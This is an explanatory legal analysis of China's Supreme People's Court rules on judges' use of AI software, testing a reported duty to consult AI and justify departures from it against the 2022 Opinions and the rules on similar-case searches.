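# Chinese court rules on consulting AI and justifying departures from its recommendations

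## How do Chinese courts decide cases, and what are smart courts?

Chinese courts use software, some of it built on artificial intelligence (AI), to find earlier cases, suggest outcomes, draft documents and monitor judges' work. In July 2022, a newspaper reported that judges must consult AI on every case and explain in writing any rejection of its advice. That December, the Supreme People's Court (SPC) published its Opinions on judicial AI. The SPC is China's highest court and also issues rules and policy documents to all lower courts. Arrangements that predate the software determine how much the SPC can require of judges through such a document and what judges risk by disagreeing with the software.

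### Who decides a case

Three levels of local court sit below the SPC: high, intermediate and primary. Under the National People's Congress's *Organic Law of People's Courts of the People's Republic of China* (2018), either a single judge or a panel hears each case. A panel has an odd number of members, at least three, and may include lay people, called people's assessors. The majority decides, and the minority's opinions go into the record. The judges sign the judgment, but the court issues it.

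Chinese law grants independence to courts, not to individual judges. Other members of a court, especially its supervisors, can therefore share in a judge's power to decide, as China Justice Observer's *Chinese Judges Shall Undergo Review and Approval Before Rendering Judgments* (2018) explains.

The supervisors are the court leaders, meaning the president, the vice-presidents and the heads of the divisions into which judges are grouped. The law requires the president to supervise adjudication. The president, vice-presidents and senior judges also sit on the adjudication committee, the court's highest internal decision-making body, which can settle the legal questions in major, difficult or complicated cases. A panel that wants the committee's help applies to the president. The panel is responsible for the facts it reports, and committee members are responsible for their own opinions and votes.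 The panel must carry out the committee's decision even if its members disagree. The judgment must state the committee's decision and the reasons for it, unless the law provides an exception.

A professional judges' meeting has less power. It brings together judges who work in the same field, such as criminal or civil law, to advise a panel on a difficult point. The panel decides whether to take the advice, but a record of the discussion goes into the case file, so anyone who later reads the file can see if the panel did not follow the advice.

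### Judges who answer for their judgments

For decades, a Chinese judge had to submit a draft judgment to the head of the division and, if necessary, the court president before issuing it. These leaders could correct the facts, the law or the wording, or send the draft back. No statute provided for this practice. China Justice Observer attributes it partly to doubts about judges' competence and ethics, and describes the complaint that leaders who had never heard the parties could shape the result while the judge who signed the judgment took the blame.

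The SPC set out to change this in the reforms that began in 2014, known as the judicial responsibility system. Chen Ruihua's (2015) study of judges' liability, *法官责任制度的三种模式*, divides the system into two requirements: those who hear a case should decide it, and those who decide it should be accountable for the decision.

The SPC put both into its *Opinions on Improving the Judicial Responsibility System of the People's Courts* (2015), which first applied to pilot courts. The Opinions barred court leaders from reviewing and signing judgments in cases they had not heard, unless the adjudication committee had decided the case. Leaders also could not say which way they leaned on a case they had not heard, except in the committee or the professional judges' meeting. In 2018 the legislature wrote the responsibility system into the Organic Law.

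Leaders kept a way in, however. The 2015 document lets them demand a report on a case's progress, and on the panel's conclusion, in four situations:

- a group dispute may affect social stability;
- a difficult and complex case has a major impact on society;
- the judgment may conflict with earlier judgments of the same court or a higher one in similar cases;
- someone has reported the judge for breaking the law in handling a case.

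A leader who objects to the panel's view cannot overrule it, but can send the case to the professional judges' meeting or the adjudication committee. The court must record what the leader suggested and when. Finder and Papagianneas's *Guidance on the Special Handling of Four Types of Cases*, which covers further SPC guidance from November 2021, describes all four types as politically or socially sensitive. That description only loosely fits cases that may conflict with earlier judgments, since an ordinary contract case could raise such a conflict. A possible departure from similar cases was thus a reason for leaders to step in years before any national document on judicial AI. Since 2023, the SPC has again encouraged leaders to review judgments.

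The 2015 Opinions make judges responsible for life for the quality of their cases. Judges are liable for unlawful adjudication if they deliberately break the law, or if their gross negligence leads to a wrong judgment with serious consequences. On paper, the rules protect honest disagreement that the judge can explain. When a higher court or a retrial later changes the result, the SPC does not allow the court to treat the case as wrongly decided if the judge merely read a provision differently and can give a reasonable professional explanation. The same protection covers disputed facts if the judge can account for them under the rules of evidence.

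Ding Lianghua (2024), in *法官责任的层次及展开*, finds that courts carried out the first demand, letting judges decide, more thoroughly than the second, holding them accountable. In 2021 the Communist Party commission that oversees the courts and police held a special meeting to press for more accountability. Judges probably don't think about formal liability most days, but each court also keeps a performance file on every judge, covering things such as the number and quality of their cases, and uses it to decide posts, awards and promotions.

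### What force SPC "opinions" have

The SPC issues two kinds of document that outsiders easily confuse. The first, the judicial interpretation, is binding. The SPC's adjudication committee must approve it. Since a 2021 amendment, it can take one of five forms: interpretation, provisions, reply, decision or rules, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor (2021), a blog by the legal scholar Susan Finder. Judges who base a judgment on an interpretation must cite it, according to China Justice Observer's summary of the SPC's rules. The SPC must file each interpretation with the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, within 30 days of publication.

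"Opinions" are policy documents and are not among the five forms. Finder explains in *The "Soft Law" of the Supreme People's Court* (2020) that they direct the lower courts, although no judge may cite them as the basis of a judgment. Accounts differ on whether they can appear in a judgment at all. As Finder understands it, judges cite them only in internal trial reports. Nie Youlun quotes the view that a judge may refer to one when giving reasons, in *司法解释性质文件备案审查的困局与出路* (2025).

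Nie mainly argues that documents without legal force can still govern what courts do. The SPC supervises the lower courts and hears appeals and retrials, so it can correct courts that ignore its wishes. His example is drunk driving. In 2013 the SPC, the national prosecutor's office and the police ministry issued very strict opinions, and most drivers caught above 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood were convicted. Courts concluded about 90,000 dangerous-driving cases that year, 9.5% of all criminal cases, and 319,000 in 2019, or 24.6%. New opinions in 2023 raised the usual threshold to 150 milligrams, and in the first half of 2024 new cases fell by 12.93%. These figures don't separate the documents' effect from that of other factors, such as more cars or more roadside tests, but the fall right after the change supports Nie's argument.

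The SPC can also press lower courts directly to follow its opinions. When it sent out further opinions on judicial responsibility in 2018, it instructed every high court in the cover notice to carry them out conscientiously and report back on how it went. Finder surmises that some policy documents matter more to local court leaders than to ordinary judges. That seems likely for documents about software, since leaders buy the software that judges use.

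Outside control is weaker. The SPC does not have to file its opinions with the legislature, though the Standing Committee can review them. This may be changing. Zhu (2026) notes in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report* that the SPC stressed bringing such documents into the filing and review system in its latest annual report.

### Why the SPC wants similar cases decided alike

Chinese officials call the aim "similar judgments for similar cases". Du (2019) explains in *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* that this means a judge's ruling should be consistent with earlier decisions of the same court, higher courts, or other courts whose decisions have guiding significance.

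Zhu reports that Chinese courts accepted 37.486 million trial and enforcement cases in 2025, 10.8% more than the year before. In Guangdong, a rich southern province, the average judge closed 246.2 cases in 2017, or about one every working day, according to a 2018 circular from the SPC's General Office, *关于2018年司法改革督察情况的通报*. Enforcement cases, which mostly involve collecting what a court has already awarded, made up 29% of the 2025 total. Gu Peidong writes in *人民法院改革取向的审视与思考* that court statistics can count what the parties see as one lawsuit as several cases, and that some courts split cases on purpose to raise their numbers. Even so, judges working at this pace have little time to look up what colleagues elsewhere decided.

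Another worry is that statutes leave a lot open to interpretation. Finder points to the slow pace and abstract language of Chinese legislation, and the SPC itself has acknowledged that courts apply different standards to cases of the same type. To a losing party, an unexplained difference can look like incompetence or bribery. Distrust of judges' discretion had justified the old system of approval by leaders, and it persisted after the SPC curtailed that system. A record of how other judges decided similar cases offers another way to control judges, because an unusual result stands out and the judge has to explain it.

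Scholars describe much the same motive. Fan Chuanming (2025), in *院庭长审判监管权的机制与动因*, lists uniform standards as one purpose of supervision by court leaders. In *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* (2025), he describes trial management since the late 1990s as a repeated pattern in which courts pass power down to judges and then find new ways to restrain its use. Du also links the drive for similar judgments to supervision, and reports that the SPC hoped to achieve this similarity through AI. *Smart courts, smart justice?*, a Leiden University dissertation on the years 2013 to 2022, adds an ideological reason, the belief among China's ruling and intellectual elite that justice must be scientific to be fair and legitimate.

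Deciding similar cases alike requires someone to judge which cases are similar. The online magazine Sixth Tone reported that the judiciary was divided on that question before the SPC offered a definition in 2020, and considered the definition still vague enough to cause disputes in difficult cases. Two road accidents may match on every fact a database records but differ on an unrecorded fact that decides the case. Consistency also doesn't guarantee a correct result, since a court that follows a mistaken line of cases repeats the mistake.

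### From local databases to smart courts

In 1986 the SPC's president told the legislature that the courts were looking into using computers for case management and for help with adjudication. A court in Nanjing tested an internal network in the mid-1990s, and courts in Shanghai and Beijing followed. For years afterwards, courts built their own systems and databases. The SPC launched a national platform for court data in December 2013, and by August 2015 it covered nearly every case in the country.

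In 2016 the SPC began to combine these efforts into the "smart court" programme, which aimed to digitise case files and build software into filing, trial, enforcement and court management. The SPC began scoring courts on their progress in 2017, and the Organic Law of 2018 requires courts to strengthen their use of information technology. Zhu notes that the SPC's most recent work report uses the term "digital courts".

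The national smart court system is a network of separate programs, not a single one that every judge uses. By the early 2020s it linked more than 3,000 courts and some 13,000 information systems. Much of the software began locally. Shanghai's high court and the speech-recognition company iFlytek developed a system for checking evidence in criminal cases, while Yunnan's high court worked on drug cases and Zhejiang's on online commerce. The SPC planned for other regions to copy what worked. A feature used in one province may therefore not exist in another.

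The software does several jobs. Retrieval programs look for similar earlier cases and give the judge a list to read. Prediction programs propose a result. Judges, law professors and a technology company began building one in 2017 for road accidents in Sichuan. It extracts facts such as the weather, the traffic lights and the vehicles from the police record and matches them with the elements of the relevant legal rules. It then compares the combination with patterns in tens of thousands of past police and court decisions and suggests a solution. Drafting assistants write all or part of a judgment or another court document for the judge to edit.

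Monitoring programs track judges' work. They can count cases, score performance or issue a deviation alert, which warns that a judgment differs from the outcome expected from earlier cases or rules. Prediction and monitoring can use the same calculation. The expected result serves as advice if the judge sees it before deciding, and as supervision if the program compares it with a finished draft and notifies the division head.

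In each of these jobs Chinese courts officially leave the decision to a person. Engineers and lawyers call this having a human in the loop, which means that someone must review or approve the machine's output before it takes effect. Suppose the Sichuan program recommends that one driver bear 70% of the loss. The judge reads the police record, notices that the program did not account for a broken traffic light, changes the figure to 50% and signs the judgment. The judge would also have met the formal requirement by signing at 70% without opening the record.

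## Do the 2022 Opinions require judges to consult AI and explain disagreement?

The Opinions that the SPC published in December 2022 do not require judges to consult AI in any case or to give a reason for rejecting its output. Article 5 gives judges a right not to use the software. However, the same article lets judges' supervisors use AI output, and Article 10 supports programs that flag unusual judgments. A judge who ignores the software's advice can therefore still face questions from a division head who has read it.

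The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) have 20 articles and apply to courts nationwide. Many deal with building systems, such as data platforms, networks and security. Under Article 2, courts aim to have a fairly complete set of AI applications by 2025 and high-level AI support for every stage of a case by 2030. Only a few articles, mainly 5, 6, 8 and 10, bear on what an individual judge must or may do.

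The SPC translated the Opinions into English itself, and a bilingual copy on a Huazhong University of Science and Technology website allows a line-by-line comparison. Neither the Chinese nor the English text requires judges to consult AI or to explain disagreeing with it. But the English is loose at several points relevant to this question, and Chinese judges work from the Chinese text.

### The right to leave AI alone

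Under Article 5, AI may not decide a case in place of a judge, however far the technology develops, and its results can serve only as a reference. Human adjudicators must make the decision and bear responsibility for it. All users have the right to choose whether to use AI assistance, and they can stop using it at any time.

That right is incompatible with a duty to consult AI on every case. The SPC also attaches no conditions to the right, so a judge who declines to use AI need not fill in a form, notify anyone or give a reason.

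The English version gives judicial power to "adjudicative authorities", and that term could mean the court as a whole. The Chinese term, 审判组织, is narrower and means the body that decides the particular case, whether a single judge, a panel or the adjudication committee. A division head who has not heard the case is none of these. Under the Chinese wording, then, the power to decide cannot pass to the software or to a supervisor who relies on it.

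It is less certain how much the right protects judges in practice. The Opinions are a policy document and give judges no way to complain if a court president tells everyone to use a new program. Article 18 also pushes courts towards using AI by calling on them to seek funding, run training and get their staff to take a full part, so that judicial AI achieves a breakthrough. A president who wants to show progress towards the 2030 target has an interest in high usage. A junior judge who never opened the program would be within the rules but might still find it awkward.

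### What the software must explain and recommend

The requirement of explanation in the Opinions applies to the software. Under Article 6, oversight bodies must be able to review, evaluate and register an AI system in a form that they can understand, test and verify. The SPC did not name these bodies. The requirement covers how the system collects and manages data, interprets legal language, reasons towards a suggested ruling and interacts with users. The SPC's English version describes the reasoning as "the logic of assisting judicial presumptions", which is hard to understand without the Chinese.

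When a court puts a system into use, Article 6 requires a plain description of its functions, performance and limits for users. For example, a judge might receive a suggestion from the Sichuan road-accident program that one driver should bear 70% of the loss. Article 6 entitles the judge to know what the program can do and where it is weak, but doesn't clearly entitle the judge to the reasons for the 70% figure.

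Article 6 also requires the process and results to be traceable, which means keeping some record of what the software produced. The SPC did not specify whether the record should include what the judge did next, but a log that engineers keep to audit the program could easily also be used to track when a judge disagreed with it.

Article 8 lists the tools that help with deciding cases. Courts are to support programs that guide and check evidence, send judges relevant laws and similar cases, assist with rulings, and draft or review documents. The stated purposes include more uniform judgments. Two details of the Chinese make the article easier to read correctly:

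- The verb for laws and similar cases is 推送, "push". The system sends the material without waiting for a request. A judge may thus have a recommendation on the screen without having consulted anything.
- The help with rulings should extend to 全案由, "all causes of action". A cause of action is a category of dispute, such as a loan or a traffic accident. The SPC wants tools for every category, which is a target for developers. It did not order judges to use a tool in every case.

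In both Chinese and English, Article 8 requires courts to support AI software. The English version begins "People's courts shall support the development of AI applications". A hurried reader could mistake "shall" for a command to judges, but the Chinese has only the verb "support".

### Supervisors are users too

The sentence in Article 5 that limits what AI may do describes AI results as a reference for both adjudication and the supervision and management of adjudication (审判监督管理). Court leaders carry out this supervision and management.

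Article 10 supports AI for "judicial management", and the first item it lists is the deviation alert. The English wording, "warning deviation of adjudicative criteria", is vague. The Chinese term, 案件裁判偏离度预警, is more exact and means an early warning based on the *degree* to which the ruling in a case deviates. That implies a measurement for each case, although the SPC did not define what the ruling deviates from or how large a gap should trigger a warning.

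Article 10 lists deviation alerts alongside checks on enforcement cases that courts closed without collecting the full debt, automatic patrols for irregular conduct by judges, and the control of corruption risks. The SPC chose this list over Article 8, which contains the aids for judges who are still deciding a case. Article 10 doesn't equate an unusual judgment with misconduct, but the grouping suggests that the SPC meant the alerts for supervisors.

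Suppose a judge never opens the recommendation in the road-accident case and sets the driver's share at 50%. The court's system still compares the draft with earlier cases, finds that they point to 70%, and warns the division head. The head cannot change the figure, but can use the SPC's 2015 rules to demand a report and send the case to the professional judges' meeting. The judge would then have to explain the 50%. None of this breaches Article 5, because the judge and the division head are both users, and each has the right to accept or decline the AI's assistance.

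The word "only" in Article 5 gives judges some protection because it also binds supervisors. If supervisors may use AI results only as a reference, an alert cannot by itself prove a judgment wrong, and a court that marked a judge down for the alert alone would be treating it as more than a reference. This is probably the best argument available to a judge in that position, but the Opinions don't make anyone responsible for enforcing the limit.

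### What the Opinions leave out

The SPC set no penalty for ignoring AI or for pressing a judge to use it. The closest provision, in Article 7, calls for ways to investigate responsibility when judicial AI creates moral or ethical risks, but it names no penalty and does not specify who would be held responsible.

A court need not tell the parties, here the two drivers, that a program suggested how to split the loss, that the judge followed the suggestion, or that an alert led the judge to reconsider. Article 11 supports software that helps litigants predict the outcome of their lawsuits, so a party might see one prediction without knowing that the judge saw another. A party who isn't told about a recommendation can hardly argue on appeal that the judge relied on a bad one.

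The Opinions also set out no procedure for disagreement. A working duty to explain would need rules on what form the explanation takes, who reads it, where it goes in the file, and whether a judge who *agrees* with the software must also give reasons. The Opinions contain none of these rules, which counts strongly against reading an implied duty into them. Their absence also leaves local courts some room. A court whose software requires a reason before it accepts an unusual draft would not obviously violate the Opinions, provided that the judge remained free to decide.

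### The newspaper report of July 2022

The contrary claim, that judges must consult AI on every case and explain in writing if they reject its recommendation, predates the Opinions by five months. Chen reported it in July 2022 in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, an article for the Hong Kong newspaper *South China Morning Post*, but gave no source.

Much of the article rests on *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court* (Xu, Sun et al., 2022), an engineering paper by Xu Jianfeng, who directed the SPC's information centre, and five co-authors. The paper describes how the SPC joined thousands of separate court systems into one network. Neither the English nor the Chinese edition contains a requirement that judges consult AI or explain why they reject its recommendations.

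The closest passage concerns what Xu and colleagues call intelligent trials. Once the system has processed a case file, it "can provide" judges with a catalogue of the file, recommended legal provisions and similar cases, draft documents, and error correction. Nothing in the passage indicates that judges have to accept this help or even look at it.

Other evidence in the paper makes a national duty even less likely. Xu and colleagues explain that financial rules require the SPC and local courts to pay for their systems separately. Local systems therefore serve their own courts first and meet the technical demands of higher courts only as far as they can. A rule that every judge must consult "the AI" assumes that every judge has much the same AI. The paper also lists rules that the SPC had recently issued to make court technology part of formal procedure, which cover online litigation, online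 mediation and the online operation of courts, but it mentions no rule on AI recommendations.

The engineers also track the network through 65 types of indicator, analysed monthly, which include user satisfaction and the accuracy of output but not how often judges reject a recommendation. The engineers would have had good reason to count rejections if thousands of judges had been filing written explanations for them, so the omission suggests that they were not. This evidence is weak, because each type covers several specific measures and the paper shows only some of them.

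Chen's article differs from the paper in places where both can be checked:

| Subject | Xu and colleagues | Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Systems accessible from the desk of every judge | AI has a role in every verdict |
| Judges' work | Clerical work down by more than 30% | Average workload down by over a third |
| Public time saved, 2019–2021 | 200,000 person-years | 1.7 billion working hours |
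| Checking of documents | Error correction for judicial documents | Software alters perceived human errors in a verdict |

Each change makes the system sound more powerful. Clerical work is only part of a judge's workload, and a system available to every judge need not play any part in a particular verdict. "Error correction" for documents could mean little more than catching a wrong name or a missing article number, whereas software that alters errors in a verdict sounds as if it overrules judges.

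The figure for hours looks like an arithmetic error. A calendar year has 8,760 hours, and 200,000 times 8,760 is about 1.75 billion, so Chen's number fits a conversion that counts every hour of the day and night. At 2,000 working hours a year, the saving would be 400 million hours.

None of this proves that Chen invented or misread the duty. The article evidently drew on other material, since it quoted a law professor and a judge who had criticised court AI in Chinese journals, and it included claims that are not from the paper, such as that the system learns from 100,000 cases a day. The sentence about consulting AI may have come from an interview, an internal notice or a local rule. But the article names no source for it, so readers cannot check it, and the comparison with Xu and colleagues is a reason not to rely on its exact wording.

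### From a news report to a "rule of the Supreme Court"

Other outlets repeated the claim and presented it as having a firmer legal basis. EurAsian Times wrote that every judge consults the system on every case "as mandated by the supreme court". The Decoder, a technology news site, went further. Its article first says that judges are "supposed to consult" an AI system before passing sentence, then describes "a rule of the Supreme Court that judges follow the advice" or justify in writing in the case documents why they did not.

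A judge can consult an AI recommendation in every case and still reject it half the time. A rule that judges *follow* the recommendations would make rejection the exception, and it would conflict with the SPC's position that AI is only a reference. Neither outlet identified the document that contained the rule.

A smaller error in the same coverage shows how such a change can happen. Xu and colleagues estimated that smart courts had saved society 302.4 billion yuan over three years. Chen rounded the sum, converted it to 45 billion US dollars, and added that it equalled about half of all lawyers' fees in China in the previous year. The Decoder reported that the system had saved the equivalent of 45 billion dollars "in legal fees", mistaking Chen's comparison for a description of the savings. No one needed to intend a distortion, and the same may be true of the reported duty to consult AI.

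### What the report may have described

The most likely source of the claim is the duty to search for similar cases. By early 2019, according to China Justice Observer, the SPC required judges to search for similar and related cases before giving judgment, under what it called a compulsory search and reporting mechanism. The site linked the SPC's interest in this mechanism to its confidence in the courts' big data and AI. A journalist could easily describe the software-based search as a duty to "consult AI" and the judge's report on it as a "written explanation". But the search is for decisions by other judges, which may support different outcomes, whereas an AI recommendation gives the judge an answer.

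Another possibility is deviation alerts, which some local programs use to warn judges of an unusual result before they issue the document. If the judge were then asked for reasons, that would feel much like a duty to explain rejecting the AI's recommendation. This fits the part of Chen's sentence about explaining disagreement better than the part about consulting AI, since a judge can receive an alert without having consulted AI.

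The words "every case" may come from a misreading of what the national data platform covers. Xu and colleagues present its near-complete coverage of cases as an achievement, but coverage here means only that information about each case goes into a central database. A reader could take it to mean that AI advises on each case.

If the SPC imposed a general duty before July 2022, Article 5 contradicted it that December. The Opinions neither mention nor repeal an earlier duty, which makes it more likely that none existed as a national rule, although an unpublished instruction remains possible. Either way, the claim does not describe the SPC's published policy since December 2022.

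### The SPC's position in 2026

The SPC has since repeated the main points of Article 5. Its president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature on 9 March 2026 that work on AI-assisted trial systems must proceed steadily and prudently. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reported that he also said AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

The same work report also shows that supervision remains a priority. According to Zhu's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*, its technology section highlights a single platform for all courts, known as 一张网 or "one network", which enables "full-process" supervision of each case. A common platform could remove one of the practical obstacles that Xu and colleagues described in 2022, because the SPC could add a recommendation, an alert or a box for reasons once and have it appear on every judge's screen.

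*法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026), an SPC account dated 20 November, describes an application built on a large AI model that some intermediate and primary courts are already testing inside the one-network platform. The SPC says China holds the intellectual property in the model, which developers trained on laws, judicial interpretations, policy documents and large numbers of court cases. In 2022 court programs typically retrieved documents or calculated an expected result. A model of this kind can also write out the reasoning for an outcome, so a judge who disagrees has more to address.

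The SPC is drafting rules to match, titled *Opinions on Regulating AI-Assisted Adjudication Work* (关于规范人工智能辅助审判工作的意见). *Legal Daily* reported that the SPC wants to fill gaps in its existing rules and keep further trials orderly. Zhang Jun chaired two meetings on the draft with legislators, academics, lawyers and officials. One of the academics was Zhang Linghan, the law professor whom Chen's article quoted in 2022 as warning that technology companies might erode judicial power. Those present agreed that judges must lead, with technology assisting them, and that courts must never sacrifice quality and fairness for efficiency.

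Some suggestions at the meetings directly concern disagreement with AI. One speaker wanted the SPC to consult more front-line judges. An official proposed a separate chapter for the red lines and the list of prohibited uses, which implies that the draft already contains some. Another asked the SPC to distinguish generative AI from "big data" AI and specify which the rules cover. A deviation alert may rely on a statistical comparison with past cases and generate no text. If the new Opinions covered only generative AI, they might give judges detailed protection against a chatbot's draft but none against such an alert.

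As of late November 2026 the document was still a draft, so the 2022 Opinions remain the SPC's main statement on how judges may use AI. They are easy to confuse with the *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law*, which the SPC released on 7 September 2026. The September Opinions have 24 articles on how to decide lawsuits about AI, with subjects that include face-swapping, false statements by chatbots, self-driving cars and the training of models, according to the SPC's announcement. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court* (2026) describes them as the SPC's first policy document on such disputes. A judge hearing a claim over a self-driving car's crash would turn to the September Opinions to decide it, but Article 5 of the 2022 Opinions is still the relevant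 text on the judge's own use of a program that suggests how to divide the loss.

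## When must a judge search for similar cases and explain a departure from them?

Written rules require Chinese judges to search for similar earlier cases and, in some situations, to explain why they will decide differently. None of these rules requires a judge to consult an AI recommendation or to give reasons for rejecting one, although software often runs the search. The SPC has widened the duty to search since 2017, and on paper it now covers almost every case.

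### From habit to requirement

Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People’s Court to require prior case search* (2017) reports that the SPC made it compulsory for judges to search for earlier cases from 1 May 2017, in opinions on judicial responsibility and trial supervision. The article describes the practice as already prevalent.

Even the SPC was slow to put the order into practice. In *How “Case Law” Works in the Chinese Courts*, the law student Yuan recalls a 2018 internship at the Third Circuit Court, a regional branch of the SPC. As far as Yuan could see, no SPC rule yet required a search, but some judges and assistants searched anyway. In a report on a complicated retrial, one assistant cited high court decisions that supported her view and refuted, point by point, a contrary decision by another SPC branch. Yuan regretted that such an analysis did not appear in the final judgment.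 In 2019 Yuan heard that a vice-president of the branch wanted a list of similar cases at the end of every retrial report.

In December 2018 the SPC issued further opinions on judicial responsibility, which told all courts to set up a system of compulsory searches for similar cases. If a case involves a dispute over how to apply the law, or if its result might conflict with those in similar cases, the judge in charge must write a search report. This judge, the panel member who prepares the case for the others, then explains the report when the panel deliberates or at the professional judges' meeting.

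The 2018 opinions also contain a duty that closely resembles the one in Chen's newspaper article of July 2022. A judgment that may set a new standard, or change one that the same court or a higher court has applied in similar cases, must go to the professional judges' meeting or the adjudication committee. If the panel rejects the unanimous or majority view of the meeting, it must note this in the court's case-handling system, give its reasons and ask the division head and the president to supervise. They can then send the case to the adjudication committee.

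This is a true duty to explain departures, since a panel that accepts the meeting's view need not write down why. But the recommendation comes from colleagues. Someone who heard that Chinese judges must type their reasons into a computer system when they reject a recommendation could easily have assumed that the computer made it. This is only a guess about Chen's source, but it accounts for the written explanation better than the search duty alone does.

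### The 2020 Guiding Opinions

The main national rule on searching for similar cases is a set of Guiding Opinions that the SPC issued on 27 July 2020. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People’s Court’s new guidance on similar case search* notes that, like the SPC's other opinions, they are policy, not a judicial interpretation. They still appear to be in use. In December 2024, Finder's post *Update on the People’s Court Case Database* treated a revision as a possibility, and Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People’s Court Typical Cases* still referred readers to a summary of the 2020 text.

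Article 2 makes a search compulsory in four situations:

- someone proposes to send the case to the professional judges' meeting or the adjudication committee;
- there is no clear rule for deciding the case, or courts have not yet settled on one;
- the president or a division head orders a search under their supervisory powers;
- the case needs a search for some other reason.

A routine case under settled law is therefore normally exempt. Wang Yan and Sun Muran, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, thought this wording ensured searches in major and difficult cases while letting courts skip them in ordinary ones. The fourth situation is vague enough that a court could use it to require more searches.

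Under Article 1, a similar case is one that has produced an effective judgment and resembles the pending case in its basic facts, disputed points, legal issues and so on. It isn't clear how much has to match. Library of Congress' *China* (2020) puts "or" between the items, so any one of them might be enough, but the Chinese text only lists them. Article 6 leaves the comparison to the judge in charge.

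Article 4 ranks the cases to look for:

1. guiding cases, which the SPC selects and publishes for courts to refer to;
2. "typical" cases, which the SPC publishes as models, and the SPC's own judgments;
3. reference cases and judgments from the high court of the province;
4. judgments from the court one level up and from the judge's own court.

Except when searching guiding cases, the judge looks first at cases from the past three years. A judge who finds a similar case at one level may skip the lower levels. The judge can therefore stop after finding one Supreme People's Court (SPC) judgment from last year, even if several high court judgments support a different result.

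Judges in some fields prefer particular sources of cases. Yu Tongzhi, a senior SPC judge, wrote that the first choice in criminal work was the collection of cases in *Reference to Criminal Trial*, a journal he helped edit.

The judge records the search in the trial report, an internal memorandum on the case, or in a separate search report. Article 8 requires the record to include details such as the database, the search method, the results, the main points of the similar cases and how the judge used them. The report goes into the case file, but Supreme People's Court Monitor notes that parties and their lawyers cannot read trial reports. Under Article 13, each court compiles its searches from time to time, circulates the results within the court system and files them with the court above it.

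The judge's duty depends on the kind of case the search finds. Courts should "refer to" (参照) a similar guiding case unless a newer law, judicial interpretation or guiding case has superseded it. Guo Feng, a former SPC judge, has called guiding cases "de facto binding". Other cases are only for consideration (参考). A judge who follows a guiding case cites it as a reason for the decision, but the legal basis must still be a statute or another source of law.

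Article 10 also requires courts to respond when a prosecutor, party or lawyer submits a case. If it is a guiding case, the court must state in its judgment whether it referred to the case and why. It must give these reasons whether or not it follows the case. For any other kind of case, the court can answer orally or in some other way. Finder suspected that judges would mostly answer orally, because the responsibility system gives them a reason to limit their risk.

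When a search finds similar cases that contradict each other, Article 11 refers courts to a procedure that the SPC created in October 2019. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People’s Court Establishes a Mechanism for Resolving Inconsistent Decisions* describes this procedure as a response to the old problem of courts deciding the same issue differently, even within the SPC.

Four days after the Guiding Opinions, the SPC explained how the search fits in with the courts' internal meetings, in another document on judicial responsibility. The search filters out some disagreements, the professional judges' meeting advises on those that remain, and the adjudication committee settles them. The disagreements covered include those between a panel and its court leaders.

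### Beijing and Jiangsu

Two high courts made their own rules before the national rule was issued. In December 2019 Beijing's high court required a search in all ordinary civil cases, even when the law was clear. Jiangsu's high court issued provisions on "compulsory" search reports on 14 July 2020, two weeks before the national rule. Wang and Sun found the Beijing rule more detailed than the national one, and the Jiangsu rule about as general. They inferred that the SPC preferred to let individual courts decide how much searching to do.

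Beijing's rule required judges to search for similar judgments in every ordinary civil case. It did not apply to other kinds of cases or to courts outside the city.

### The 2021 Implementing Measures

In December 2021 the SPC went further with its Implementing Measures for the Unified Application of Laws. Article 6 lists nine situations that call for a search, including cases that are major, difficult or sensitive, cases that may conflict with an SPC judgment, and cases in which someone has accused the judge of breaking the law. Under Article 10, a panel must suggest sending a case to the professional judges' meeting if its proposed outcome is inconsistent with a guiding case or with the SPC's judgments in similar cases, or if it would create a new standard. If confidentiality rules out a meeting, court leaders can approve sending the case straight to the adjudication committee.

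It is unclear which courts this binds. The law firm CMS's *PRC Supreme People's Court Enacts New Document to Unify Standards for Application* (2021) mostly treats the panels and the committee as belonging to the SPC, but concludes that the Measures regulate the internal work of "the SPC and other People's Courts". Yuan cites the Measures when describing courts in general.

The Measures are best read as binding only the SPC's panels and serving other courts as a model. They let the judge limit the search to guiding cases and SPC judgments, which makes sense for an SPC judge but would leave a primary court judge unaware of decisions by the courts immediately above. One trigger for a search is a protest by the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecutor's office and the SPC's counterpart. The Measures also assign tasks to the SPC's divisions and its trial management office. Lower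 courts gain little freedom from not being bound, because the 2018 opinions already require them to refer a judgment that may change a higher court's standard.

### The Case Database

The People's Court Case Database opened to judges and the public on 27 February 2024. It contains guiding cases and a new category of "reference cases" (参考案例), which the SPC reviews and approves. Translators use the same English term for a different category, the cases that high courts publish, which rank third in the 2020 list. According to the officials who drafted the database's procedures, the new reference cases carry more weight than any other cases except guiding cases.

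Each entry is an edited account, not the original judgment. A newspaper report on the launch gave the example of a case about a Beijing employee who worked online outside office hours. Under that case, such work counts as overtime if it is substantial and clearly takes up the employee's rest time.

The procedures for using the database are dated 7 May 2024 and took effect the next day, according to Mok's *Supreme People's Court, Work Rules for the Development and Operation* (2024). Wininger translates the three articles that matter most here in *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation*.

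Article 19 requires courts to search the database "when hearing a case" and to decide with reference to similar cases in it. On its wording, the duty covers every case, without the limits in the 2020 rule. Zhou Jiahai and colleagues at the SPC's research office also say, without qualification, that courts hearing cases should search the database. Finder, however, describes the requirement as part of a similar-case search, which could mean that those limits still apply.

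Of the national rules on searching, this one comes closest to the reported duty to consult AI on every case. It cannot have been Chen's source, because the SPC adopted it almost two years after Chen's article appeared.

Article 21 allows judges to use a database case's reasoning to support their own, but not as the legal basis of the judgment. If a party or prosecutor relies on a database case, the court must respond in the judgment. In 2020 the SPC required a written response only for guiding cases, so parties can now get one on many more cases.

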